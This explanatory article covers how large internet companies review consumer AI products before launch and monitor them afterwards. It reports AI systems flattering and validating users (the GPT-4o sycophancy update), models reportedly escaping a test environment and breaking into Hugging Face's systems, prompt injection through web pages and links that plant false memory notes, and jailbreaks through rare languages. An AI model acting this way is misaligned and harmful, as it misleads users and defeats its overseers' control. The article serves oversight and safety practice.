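# Independent review before launch and monitoring after release of consumer AI products at large internet companies

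## What launch review and post-release monitoring are

In a launch review, people who did not build a new product or feature assess it before its release. Post-release monitoring is the continuing collection and study of signs that a released product is causing harm or failing. Large internet companies use the two together for their consumer AI products, including chatbots, image generators, health assistants and many smaller features inside search engines and messaging apps. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) states that the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reviews an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month for privacy alone, according to its *Privacy Progress Update*.

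Companies give different names to the roles and steps involved, and an invented case is the easiest way to introduce them.

### One launch, from proposal to correction

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that has a hundred million weekly users and keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. The *product team* proposes to give it a memory. This team consists of the engineers, designers and managers who build the chatbot, and the company judges them on its launch and growth. The software would write short notes about each user ("has two children", "is training for a marathon") and load them at the start of later conversations. In early trials, people who have the feature come back more often, which pleases the team.

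The team files a description and answers some factual questions, such as whether the feature stores personal data and whether children can use it. The company uses the answers for *triage*, the sorting of proposed launches by risk. A feature that keeps notes on people's lives goes to the *reviewing body*, the people outside the product team who assess a launch and can approve it, attach conditions, delay it or refuse it. The reviewers want evidence, so testers try to make the feature misbehave, a practice known as *red teaming*. One tester hides an instruction in a web page so that the chatbot stores a false note about any user who asks for a summary of the page. An *automated evaluation*, which runs thousands of prepared prompts through the chatbot and uses software to score the answers, reveals that the chatbot also sometimes records a diagnosis that the user mentioned only in passing.

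The product team adds *safeguards*, measures that lower a risk. Text from a web page can no longer produce a note. The chatbot asks before it stores anything about health, users get a page where they can read and delete their notes, and the feature stays off for anyone under eighteen. Someone must still accept the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. For example, on a tablet that a family shares, the chatbot may mention one person's illness to another. A vice-president accepts this risk in writing, and the feature passes the *launch gate*, a point in the release process that a product cannot pass without a recorded decision. A gate can be as simple as a setting in the release software that stays locked until the decision is on file.

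The company then begins a *staged release*. It gives the feature to employees first, then to one per cent of users, then to ten per cent, with a check before each expansion. Monitoring starts with the first stage and continues after the last. In the seventh week, the staff who read complaints notice that some users had once told the chatbot they suspected a spouse or an employer of plotting against them. The chatbot had recorded the suspicion as a fact in its notes, and each later conversation built on it. No test had lasted longer than a single conversation. The company declares an *incident*, a harm or failure serious enough to need a coordinated response, and performs a *rollback*, returning the chatbot to its earlier version without memory. The existing notes remain, so someone must also decide what to do with them. Engineers change how the software records beliefs, the reviewers add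 a test that simulates two months of conversation, and the feature starts again at one per cent of users. If the reviewers conclude that they should have asked for such a test before launch, the problem counts as a *missed failure*.

The planted note resembles real cases. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes protections against manipulated memory in its assistants and draws on cases that the researchers Johann Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror reported to the company. Microsoft's own researchers have also found links, often behind buttons marked "summarize with AI", that carry hidden instructions to favour certain products in later recommendations.

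### Why consumer AI is harder to review than ordinary software

Much of this procedure comes from ordinary software engineering. Programmers monitored released software long before modern AI. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that by 2008 the field was settling on a common set of practices for checking quality from development through operation. AI products fit those practices badly.

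One difference between AI products and conventional software is that AI outputs vary. A calculator gives the same answer to the same sum every time, but a chatbot typically draws each reply by chance from a range of likely ones, so the same question may produce ninety-nine harmless answers and one harmful one. Microsoft encountered this with MAI-Image-2, which generates images from written descriptions. Staff reviewed more than 2,000 generated images and judged a very small number potentially harmful, including one of a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Further testing produced such images only sporadically, which Microsoft attributed to random variation. Reviewers can't trace a problem like this to a faulty line of code and send it back for correction.

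Variation between replies matters because these products have so many users. If a fault occurs with probability *p* in each reply, the chance that 2,000 independent replies contain no fault is (1 − *p*)^2000, which stays above 5 per cent as long as *p* is below about 0.0015. A test of 2,000 replies that finds no faults is therefore compatible with about one bad reply in 670. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At one reply each, that rate would mean roughly 750,000 bad replies a week. Companies can run much larger tests, but nearly all of those tests will miss a fault that occurs once in ten million replies, which would still reach about fifty people a week. The calculation also overstates how well tests detect faults, because it assumes that test prompts resemble what users type.

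Another difficulty is that a company can replace a chatbot's model with a retrained one while the chatbot's name, interface and approval on file stay the same. Willison (2025) notes that the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT had five major updates after launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update of 25 April 2025 made the model "noticeably more sycophantic". It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began a rollback three days later. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* attributes the change to the combined effect of several training adjustments, which ChatGPT's new memory feature made stronger. OpenAI's usual evaluations did not detect the problem, and none of them tested for excessive agreeableness. An appendix to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* lists, among the ways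 AI differs from traditional software, that intentional or unintentional changes during training may fundamentally alter how a system performs.

People use chatbots for almost anything, unlike a tax program, which they use only for taxes. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* quotes the company's admission that people had come to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen much less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Microsoft counts over 50 million health questions a day across its consumer products, and nearly one in five of the health conversations in its Copilot assistant involve a person's own symptoms. Reviewing Copilot as a general assistant therefore also means reviewing a medical adviser, even if the review documents don't mention that use.

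### Why the product team does not judge alone

Incentives are part of the case against letting a product team decide when its product is ready, although the team knows the product best and this would be the cheapest arrangement. A manager whose standing depends on a launch has a reason to interpret an ambiguous test result favorably. Even a sincere engineer who has spent a year on the feature has a reason to do the same. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) recommends independent review to counter such internal biases and potential conflicts of interest. Rao and colleagues also list competitive pressure among the barriers to oversight they collected from workshops with practitioners.

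Before the ChatGPT update launched, expert testers reported that the model "felt slightly off", according to OpenAI's account as quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. The company went ahead because the users who tried the model liked it. It is hard to say whether an outside body would have stopped the launch, since the testers had no measurements to support their impression and the evidence for launching was quantitative.

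The other reason is expertise, since few product teams employ a paediatrician or a specialist in chemical weapons. Before releasing Copilot Health, which combines users' questions with their medical records and data from wearable devices, Microsoft had it evaluated by more than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries and by members of the public. Over the past year, Microsoft also worked with ten outside firms on general AI risk and with eight firms and government institutes on severe dangers such as biological and cyber weapons. A central body can maintain these relationships and apply what it learns from one launch to the next.

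Reviewers from outside the product team lack time and familiarity with the product. Meta's 1,400 reviews a month come to about 65 every working day. Many of these must be minor, but even for a major launch, reviewers have only a few weeks to learn about a product that its builders have worked on for months. They depend heavily on documents the product team wrote and tests it ran, so they have difficulty seeing weaknesses the team has not noticed or mentioned. More generally, NIST says that people in charge of one part of an AI system's development often lack full visibility into the others. Companies try to narrow the gap by placing specialists inside the product groups, as Meta does for privacy and Microsoft does with its "responsible AI champions". These specialists know more about the product, but they may also come to share the loyalties that outside review exists to correct.

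Outside reviewers also have a bias. If colleagues blame them for every harm but give them no credit for successful launches, they will tend to ask for another test, which delays a product that might have helped users.

### Origins

Much of what companies now do for AI was already routine for personal data. At Facebook (now Meta), launch review began with privacy, under legal pressure. The company settled with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2011, and a second agreement in 2019 required it to review new and changed products for privacy before release. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product privacy, says the company realised in the summer of 2019 that it needed to invest far more in privacy. Meta says it has since spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme and has over 3,000 people working mainly on privacy. Specialists from several departments review each project and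 decide what must change before launch. If the product team disagrees, the dispute goes to senior product and policy managers and, finally, to the chief executive.

Google began with a statement of ethics, its AI Principles, which it published in June 2018 after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. The original text, which the company rewrote in 2025, listed aims for its AI work and uses it would not pursue. Such principles settle few cases by themselves, so somebody has to apply them to particular products. Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024) describes how the company came to do this. Reviewers assess risk once for the model and again for the product that contains it, because the risks may differ. Testers attack the product before launch and continue to do so afterwards.

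In 2019, Microsoft wrote its first Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook that turns its principles into requirements for product teams. It revised the Standard in 2022, added requirements for generative AI in 2023, and later issued guidance on newer capabilities such as persistent memory. Over the past year, more than 80 employees from over 30 teams have rebuilt the Standard so that a fixed core applies to every model, platform and application, while separate rules cover particular situations such as emotionally sensitive conversation. Since 2019, the company has also run a closer central review of *Sensitive Uses*, its name for uses of AI with potentially serious consequences. That review has handled over 1,900 submissions, almost a quarter of them in the year to June 2026.

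### The four functions of the NIST framework

Microsoft organises this work under four headings from the AI Risk Management Framework: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST published the framework in 2023 as a voluntary guide for organisations of any size and sector. The current online edition of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) explains that the agency is revising the text, partly because the White House instructed it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

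*Govern* covers the standing arrangements: policies, training, an inventory of AI systems, and clearly assigned roles. NIST wants executives to take responsibility for decisions about risk. In the invented launch, *Govern* includes the rule that a memory feature needs review and the vice-president's duty to sign.

*Map* means working out the system's context, including who will use it, for what purposes (intended or not), and whom it could hurt. For the chatbot, someone should consider teenagers, shared tablets and people in distress at this stage. The results inform an early decision on whether to build or release the system.

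To *measure* is to test for the risks on that map, before release and regularly during operation. NIST says the organisation should also document the risks that it will not or cannot measure. If the invented company had done this, it would have recorded before launch that nobody had tested the memory over several weeks.

*Manage* means deciding whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each risk. It covers safeguards, monitoring plans, incident response and ways to switch a system off. It also covers recording residual risk, which NIST defines as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Residual risk therefore includes both risks that nobody built a safeguard for and the risk that remains when a safeguard works imperfectly.

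The four functions have no fixed order. Govern applies throughout the other three, and NIST expects organisations to repeat the cycle. In the invented company's case, the complaints in the seventh week would lead it to map its risks again and then take new measurements. Microsoft reports that it mapped, measured and managed the risks of its consumer Copilot before release, and it now lists the same three activities for the period after release. Between the two, it has added a centrally managed review of the decision to launch. The framework calls for organisations to determine whether deployment should proceed, but does not specify who decides or how much evidence is enough, so a company with a strict launch review and one that lets its product teams approve their own work could both reasonably say that they follow it.

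## Deciding which launches need review

A company that releases thousands of AI features a year can't examine all of them closely, so it needs a quick way to pick out the few that could do serious harm. It has to choose them with very little information, often before anyone outside the product team has used the feature. Errors at this stage are also hard to notice, because a launch that never reached reviewers may have no review file for anyone to reread after an incident.

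### From inventory to routing

To decide which launches need review, a company needs an inventory of its AI models, the products that contain them and the people responsible for each. Without one, a product can reach the public before anyone asks whether it needs review. The inventory should also link models to products, so that when testers find a fault in a model, the company knows which features use it. Microsoft keeps inventories of its models and services. Its rebuilt Standard first requires every team to "know" its technology, which means working out whether any capability or use needs extra assessment. When Microsoft deploys an AI application from another developer, staff record the application's intended uses, setting and known limitations in a registry.

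The product team then fills in an *intake form*. The best questions are factual ones whose answers a colleague could check, such as whether people under eighteen can open the feature or whether it can send a message without the user's approval. A team asked whether its feature is risky will give an opinion, and it has a stake in the answer. On Microsoft's impact assessment template, a team lists where its system runs now, where it will run in the upcoming release and where it might run later, so a reviewer can spot a move into a new country by comparing two lines.

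A fixed rule turns the answers into a *risk level*. A company might put a tool that corrects spelling at the lowest level, a general chatbot in the middle, and a feature that interprets symptoms or spends the user's money at the top. Letting one serious answer decide the level is safer than adding up points, because a feature that calculates drug doses but stores no data and has few users could get fewer points than a word game with millions of players.

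*Routing* means assigning a launch the reviewers and requirements that fit its level and particular risks. At the lowest level, the team may only have to switch on standard filters and pass an automated evaluation. A homework helper for twelve-year-olds might go to child safety and privacy specialists at the same time.

### When a change reopens the review

A review covers the product as it was at the time of the decision, so the company also needs a rule for which later changes require another review. The 2022 edition of Microsoft's Standard required teams to write an impact assessment early in development and have it approved before building began. Teams had to revisit the assessment at least once a year, whenever they added an intended use, and before each new release stage.

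That wording would not have covered the April 2025 update that caused ChatGPT to flatter its users, because the update gave the product no new purpose and did not move it to a new release stage. A company could ship a similar update and not have it reviewed until the next annual check, months later. A more complete rule would name the changes that make old evidence unreliable. A new model is the clearest case, since the existing test results come from a different system. Added memory is another, as the invented chatbot's problems in its seventh week illustrate.

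Adding languages or forms of input also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) gives two examples from the Phi family of small language models. When one version gained more languages, testers used less common languages and scripts to get around its safeguards. A later version accepted speech, and testers found that it guessed personal attributes, most often personality or country of origin, in 27 per cent of test prompts. Testing with text alone would not have revealed this problem. Instructing the model not to make such guesses cut the figure to 0.4 per cent.

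Opening a product to younger users matters for a similar reason. Microsoft first offered Copilot Health only to selected US users aged 18 and over, to match the participants in its pre-release research. Offering it to sixteen-year-olds would add users the research didn't cover, even if the code stayed the same.

A broad rule can give reviewers too many cases. Microsoft's experts received more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024, and the company said a growing number came from teams that were replacing the model in an existing product, adding images or sound, or supporting more languages. A company can limit the work by reopening only the part of the review that the change affects. After a model update, for instance, the team could rerun the earlier tests and call in the reviewers if the results had changed.

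### Microsoft's routing rules

Over the past year, Microsoft rewrote its rules for assigning risk levels. An employee now answers a small set of fact-based questions, and software uses the answers to select the requirements that apply to the launch. For example, a chatbot that holds open-ended conversations and remembers its users must meet the rules on emotionally sensitive conversation as well as the Standard's fixed core requirements. The changes are meant to help non-experts see roughly how risky their product is, and to exempt simple launches from requirements written for dangerous ones.

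Automatic routing depends on the quality of the answers, so Microsoft added quality control to check that each assessment suits its launch. An earlier exercise indicates how such a check can work. Before the EU's bans on certain AI practices took effect in February 2025, the company sent its engineering teams a questionnaire to find systems the bans might cover. Experts read the answers and followed up with teams whose replies were unclear. The company kept the questions in its central workflow tool for teams building new systems.

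The closer central review, for Sensitive Uses, has its own entry conditions. A system qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could lead to any of the following:

- a consequential impact on a person's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that decides who gets health care first;
- significant physical or psychological injury, as with safety alerts in a factory;
- a restriction of someone's human rights, as with cameras that could discourage people from assembling in a public place.

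Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes this trigger as a simple way for internal teams and customer-facing staff to find cases that need extra scrutiny. The words "or misuse" make it stricter, because a team can't avoid review by pointing to its good intentions. People still have to judge what is foreseeable.

In practice, new capabilities also bring products into this review. Copilot Cowork, an assistant that sends emails and manages calendars, qualified because it can act on a user's behalf. Copilot Voice was reviewed in 2024 because speech was new to the product and carried its own risks, such as imitation of a real person's voice. Neither product obviously threatens anyone's legal status, safety or rights. Reviewing them anyway seems sensible, since a company knows least about the effects of capabilities it has not released before.

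The risk level also determines who tests the product. According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), an independent group called the AI Red Team attacks models and products that the company designates as high-risk. For the rest, the developers generally do their own red teaming, and the company examines the results when it assesses readiness for launch. The AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. A single operation may cover several launches, but most products probably launch without testing by the company's independent red team. A product whose risk is rated too low therefore misses both the closer review and the testers most likely to show that it needed one.

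The same report separates Sensitive Uses from *restricted uses*, on which the company places specific limits, and *unsupported uses*, which the company can foresee but did not design or evaluate the system for. Unsupported uses matter for a consumer chatbot because people will try them anyway.

Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 generative AI cases in the year to June 2026, almost twice the number for calendar 2024. In the same period it handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases, but nearly 30 per cent of these were custom systems for particular customers, so fewer were consumer products. Dividing 450 by 2,500 would not give the share of launches that get the closer review, because Sensitive Use review also covers non-generative AI.

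Microsoft describes these figures inconsistently. In one place it says that it "assessed" nearly 2,500 releases, and in another that teams submitted nearly 2,500 cases to receive guidance. A team can receive guidance without anyone having examined its finished product. Microsoft also reports the share of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps, in two ways. In its summary, the share is 30 per cent of the 2,500 releases, or about 750 launches. In its detailed account, it is "more than 30%" of the 450 Sensitive Use cases, or about 135 reviews. Both could be true, but an outsider can't tell how many agentic launches received the closer review.

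### What it costs to move the threshold

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a company has 10,000 launches a year, of which 200 are high-risk. Its intake form flags 90 per cent of those 200 and mistakenly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,800. Reviewers then receive 670 launches, of which 180 need their attention and 490 don't. The remaining 20 high-risk launches go out without review.

So although the form is right about 95 per cent of harmless launches, nearly three-quarters of the reviewers' files are false alarms. Harmless launches are so much more common that a small error rate among them outweighs a high success rate among the dangerous ones. The company can make the form stricter about what it flags, or broader, with results such as these:

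| Form | Share of high-risk launches flagged | Share of others flagged | Total reviews | High-risk launches missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 75% | 2% | 346 | 50 |
| Original | 90% | 5% | 670 | 20 |
| Broad | 97% | 15% | 1,664 | 6 |

Moving from the narrow form to the original one adds 324 reviews and catches 30 more high-risk launches, or about 11 extra reviews for each one caught. Moving from the original form to the broad one adds 994 reviews and catches 14 more, or 71 for each. Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on the harm that a missed launch can do. Seventy-one reviews are probably too many if the worst outcome is an embarrassing picture, but may be justified if it is a chatbot that encourages a teenager to commit suicide.

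The broad form may also catch fewer high-risk launches than the table suggests, because reviewers would find nothing wrong in nearly nine out of ten files and might start to skim. If they overlooked a tenth of the high-risk launches they reviewed, about 19 more would get through. The company would then be worse off than with the original form and attentive reviewers.

The company could use the broad form and have a specialist spend fifteen minutes on each of the 1,664 flagged launches to decide which ones get a full review. These checks would take 416 hours, about as long as 21 full reviews of twenty hours each. The specialist will wrongly dismiss a few launches but, unlike a scoring rule, can read a description and ask questions.

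### Legal duties to assess before release

Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and also before deploying functionalities "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to children. The law does not set a numerical test for "critical", so the company makes the first judgement. The European Commission, which enforces the law against these services, has described the duty as covering new functionalities likely to have "an impact". That reading would cover far more launches, but the narrower wording is the binding one.

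The duty applies once the Commission has designated a service for having at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. Cnam's *Summary of the formal proceedings launched within the DSA framework* lists Google Search with 364 million users and Bing with 119 million, so a new AI feature in either could trigger an assessment. A separate chatbot with 20 million European users would not trigger one, even if it were dangerous.

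The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, nearly four years after its launch. The designation brought the number of services under the stricter rules to 28. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* gives January 2027 as the deadline for ChatGPT to comply. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that smaller services have fewer obligations and answer to national authorities.

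China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt systems that an organisation develops or uses without offering them to the public. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any provider whose service has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for social mobilisation, and it sets no minimum number of users. In practice, the developer of a public chatbot files its model with the internet regulator before launch, while a company that builds a feature on someone else's filed model can usually complete a simpler local registration.

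Under the Chinese procedure, a developer must go through an official before releasing a product to the public. Under the European one, a company assesses itself, publishes a report later and undergoes a yearly independent audit, so the review depends heavily on what the company chooses to include. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that the social network X had produced three annual risk reports that neither mentioned nor assessed its built-in chatbot, Grok, as a potential risk. In late 2025 and early 2026, users had Grok alter photographs of real people, including children, to undress them or put them in sexual poses. According to Vergnolle, this produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

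Vergnolle argues that each of the three variants of Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, and therefore belonged in the reports. The Commission is still investigating. An assessment might not have prevented the images, since one of X's reports had rated the spread of such material a "low risk item", and the company might have given Grok the same rating. But assessing Grok would at least have required someone to consider what people could do with it.

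Later reports cover generative AI more, though not all in the same way. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Google had added risks from people using AI when thinking about suicide and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI features make fake intimate content easier to produce, but mostly treated it as material made elsewhere.

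### How launches escape review

X left a whole product out of its assessment. Inside a company with a working inventory, the usual routes around review are less conspicuous.

The most common weakness is probably that the product team describes its own product. Some teams will understate a risk to protect a launch date, and others will not know, for example, that a translation feature is popular with schoolchildren. Suppose that in the invented company, one in ten of the teams whose high-risk launches the form would have caught gives an answer that lowers the risk level. Eighteen more high-risk launches are then missed, raising the total from 20 to 38. The review queue also gets slightly shorter, which managers may mistake for greater efficiency. A short, stable list of questions makes it easier to understate risks, because teams soon learn which answers cause a delay. Automatic routing adds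 to the danger if nobody reads the form, as when Meta gives some teams an instant decision based on a questionnaire.

Random checks are a weak remedy because they find few of the high-risk launches that the form misses. With the original form, 20 of the 9,330 unflagged launches are high-risk, so a random sample of 500 would contain about one on average and none about a third of the time. Comparing the team's answers with records that were not written to answer the form, such as the permissions the software requests or the ages on users' accounts, and looking closely wherever they disagree is more productive.

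A team can also divide a large change into small ones, intentionally or not. An assistant might learn to remember a user's name in March, keep notes on their preferences in May, read their email in July and start sending replies in September. Each change might pass as a minor update, but the resulting product can read and answer a person's private email, and nobody has reviewed it as a whole. Reviewers can catch this if each new version is compared with the one they last approved instead of the latest release. Someone must then keep an accurate record of the approved version, and a trivial change will sometimes trigger a new review, which teams will find unfair.

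Teams can also avoid review by calling a launch an experiment. Many companies let teams run trials with little oversight, with good reason, because trials help them discover problems. But a trial on one per cent of a chatbot's 500 million weekly users reaches five million people. Even a small trial can involve serious matters. The private preview of Smart Impression, a Microsoft tool that drafts the conclusions of radiology reports, included just over 100 radiologists and covered 40,000 reports. Microsoft treated the tool as a Sensitive Use and required a radiologist to approve every draft before it entered a patient's record.

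A triage rule can be based on how many people a trial will reach, whether they know they are in it, and whether the company can undo its effects, rather than on the trial's label. Under such a rule, a week's test of a new summary style on employees could go ahead without review, but a trial of medical advice on members of the public would need review even if only a hundred people took part.

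## Placing and staffing the reviewing body

Once triage has marked a launch for closer review, people outside the product team have to examine it. The same company employs them, so they can't be independent in the way a court or a regulator is. The company can still give them more or less independence, and most of the difference is visible in an organisation chart, a budget or a written procedure.

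### The parts of independence

The reporting line determines who sets the reviewers' pay and promotions. If the reviewers work for the vice-president in charge of a chatbot, their manager also answers for the chatbot's growth. Moving them to the legal department removes that conflict but may change what they look for, since lawyers tend to worry most about harms that lead to lawsuits.

Reviewers with a good reporting line can still be helpless if a product executive controls their budget. When a company charges each product group for the reviewers it uses, a group that finds them troublesome can ask for fewer.

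Reviewers differ in their *power to block* a launch. Some can only make recommendations, so they have to persuade someone else to stop it. Others must approve a product before it can launch, unless a senior manager overrules them in writing, so the product team has to do the persuading. This difference probably decides many close cases when a launch event is two days away.

Reviewers' access to evidence is easy to overlook. Reviewers who can try the release version and read the raw test results can judge a product much better than those who see only the product team's slides. Who hears appeals also matters. A product team that can appeal to the head of its own division has little reason to fear a refusal. A chief executive hears both sides but is also responsible for the company's growth.

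Finally, reviewers need protection when they dissent, because the people whose launch they delay may later have a say in their careers. Over the past year, Microsoft has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, forbids large AI developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so it would not protect a reviewer who objects to a chatbot's effect on lonely teenagers.

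Article 41 of the EU's Digital Services Act sets several separate conditions for independence. Very large platforms and search engines must have a compliance function that is independent of their operations and has enough authority and resources. Its head reports directly to the company's management body and cannot be removed without that body's approval. The article does not give the compliance function a veto over launches.

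### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI has published unusually detailed rules, so an outsider can check them against most of these conditions. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets up a Safety Advisory Group of employees to assess models that might cause severe harm. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, provides the resources for safeguards, accepts any residual risk and decides whether to launch. The group makes recommendations, but management can decide without it, since the rules state that it cannot "filibuster".

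The group therefore has little independence in its reporting line, budget or blocking power, but it does better on access to evidence. Every covered model goes through automated evaluations, and the group receives the results along with a report on the planned safeguards. It can ask for deeper research or an outside expert's opinion, and it decides whether a doubtful case falls under the framework. OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can request a summary. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* points out that the framework doesn't name the members, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any of them helped build the models they assess.

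One can reasonably argue that such a group should have no veto. Specialists in catastrophic risk may give too little weight to a product's benefits, and a single executive who formally accepts the risk can't blame a committee afterwards. This argument holds only if someone above the executive can reverse a bad decision.

At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees major model releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved, according to the company's update on its voluntary safety commitments (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024, shortly after several safety leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". Fortune (2024) noted that Sam Altman, the chief executive, would sit on the committee and so help oversee his own decisions. Altman left it that September, and Zico Kolter,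 a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

The committee has used that power. Kolter testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up models many other times. He said nobody at the company resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, welcomes this testimony but notes that the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

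The critics mainly object to the committee's lack of staff and its members' overlapping loyalties. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which oversees the company, and its members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them with oversight. Every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board, even though the two boards are supposed to have different duties. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who worked on AI standards for the US government, to its board and the safety committee. Christiano will be only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so the appointment reduces the overlap, but it doesn't give the committee a staff.

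Staff matter because a committee can't act on a problem it hasn't heard about. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Employees had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that there was no need to stop it. Not For Private Gain says it is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

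For a consumer chatbot, the scope of these arrangements matters at least as much as their independence. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It covers small updates only if they make a model unexpectedly more capable. An update released the same month, which made ChatGPT flatter its users, probably fell outside the framework because flattery was a change in behaviour rather than a new capability. A company could therefore have a strong reviewing body for catastrophic risks and still leave everyday harms to people with much less authority.

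### Central offices, embedded reviewers and committees

A *central office* can apply one standard to every product, and its staff notice when several teams make the same mistake. But it is separate from the product teams, which often involve it late, when a safeguard that would have taken an afternoon to design earlier requires rebuilding the feature.

*Embedded reviewers* work inside a product group and hear about a feature early in its design, so they can change it before anyone becomes attached to it. Meta has embedded privacy teams, and its product teams spend an average of six to eight weeks, twice a year, planning privacy work. Meta also makes privacy part of engineers' performance evaluations. But embedded reviewers often depend on the product group for promotion, and reviewers in different groups may come to apply different standards, so one group could approve a chatbot that another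 would reject.

A *committee of executives* has authority that neither of the others has. It can move engineers to a neglected safeguard or settle a dispute between the legal and product departments. But it has very little time. If it met for four eight-hour days a year and did nothing but review cases, 450 cases would get about four minutes each. Its members may also run products themselves, which gives them a reason to be lenient with others in the hope of getting the same treatment later. Such a committee is more useful for making rules and hearing the hardest disputes than for reviewing launches.

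Large companies therefore mix the three. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) also describes separate launch reviews for models and for the applications built on them.

| Company | Who reviews | Who stands above them |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Office of Responsible AI and other central teams, with "champions" in product groups | Responsible AI Council of executives; a board committee |
| Google | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum for models; central experts and separate forums for applications | AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet directors, which advises on long-term questions |
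| Meta (privacy) | Specialists from several departments, with embedded privacy teams | Product and policy leaders, then the chief executive; an independent board committee |
| OpenAI (severe risks) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee; a board committee |

At Microsoft, the Office of Responsible AI runs the Sensitive Uses programme. In 2025 it also began a programme for new capabilities that no formal policy covers yet, such as memory and software that operates a computer. Natasha Crampton is the company's Chief Responsible AI Officer. A council above the office holds quarterly oversight meetings, led by Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. Its members are corporate vice-presidents from engineering, sales and other functions. Leaders in each division help them put policy into practice, and staff known as champions do the daily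 work with product teams. Scott is also executive vice-president of AI, so he has a large stake in what the council oversees. His position gives the council influence over engineers but makes it somewhat less independent.

Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, has a forum that approves model releases. Applications go through Google's launch software, central risk reviews by experts and forums of their own. Reviewing applications separately makes sense because a model that is safe in a search engine may not be safe in a toy. However, both reviews can miss a risk if each relies on the other to cover it. The model's reviewers may assume that each application will add a filter for medical advice, while the application's reviewers assume that the model has already learned to handle it. A written list of what the model review did not test would help if someone had to address each item.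 Google DeepMind also builds the models its forum approves, so the forum's independence depends on who sits on it.

Meta's privacy programme is the most elaborate of these, although it covers only one kind of risk. Its head, Michel Protti, came from product marketing, according to Meta's company profile *Michel Protti*. This may help in arguments with product managers, since Protti knows how they think. A second privacy chief, Erin Egan, handles policy and brings outside experts into product decisions. The board's Privacy and Product Compliance Committee consists of independent directors and meets at least quarterly. The chief executive still has the final say in disputes over a launch, as at OpenAI.

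Naver, which runs South Korea's largest search engine, makes the formal decision at a higher level. Its *AI Safety Framework* (2024) describes a Future AI Center that brings teams together to discuss the risks of AI systems, a working group that selects issues for the board, and a board or risk committee that makes the final decision. A board is further removed from launch deadlines than a chief executive, but it also meets rarely and knows the products less well, so its decisions depend heavily on what the working group passes on. In China, trial rules on ethics review that took effect in December 2023 require organisations doing ethically sensitive AI research to set up committees of at least seven people, including some from outside the organisation. Companies elsewhere can choose whether to include outsiders, though the Chinese rules concern research more than product launches.

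### Three lines of defence

Banks and auditors have a standard way of dividing such work, called the *three lines of defence*. The people who run a business activity form the first line and are responsible for its risks. Specialists in risk, law and compliance form the second, setting rules and checking that the first line follows them. Internal auditors form the third and report to the board on whether the other two do their jobs.

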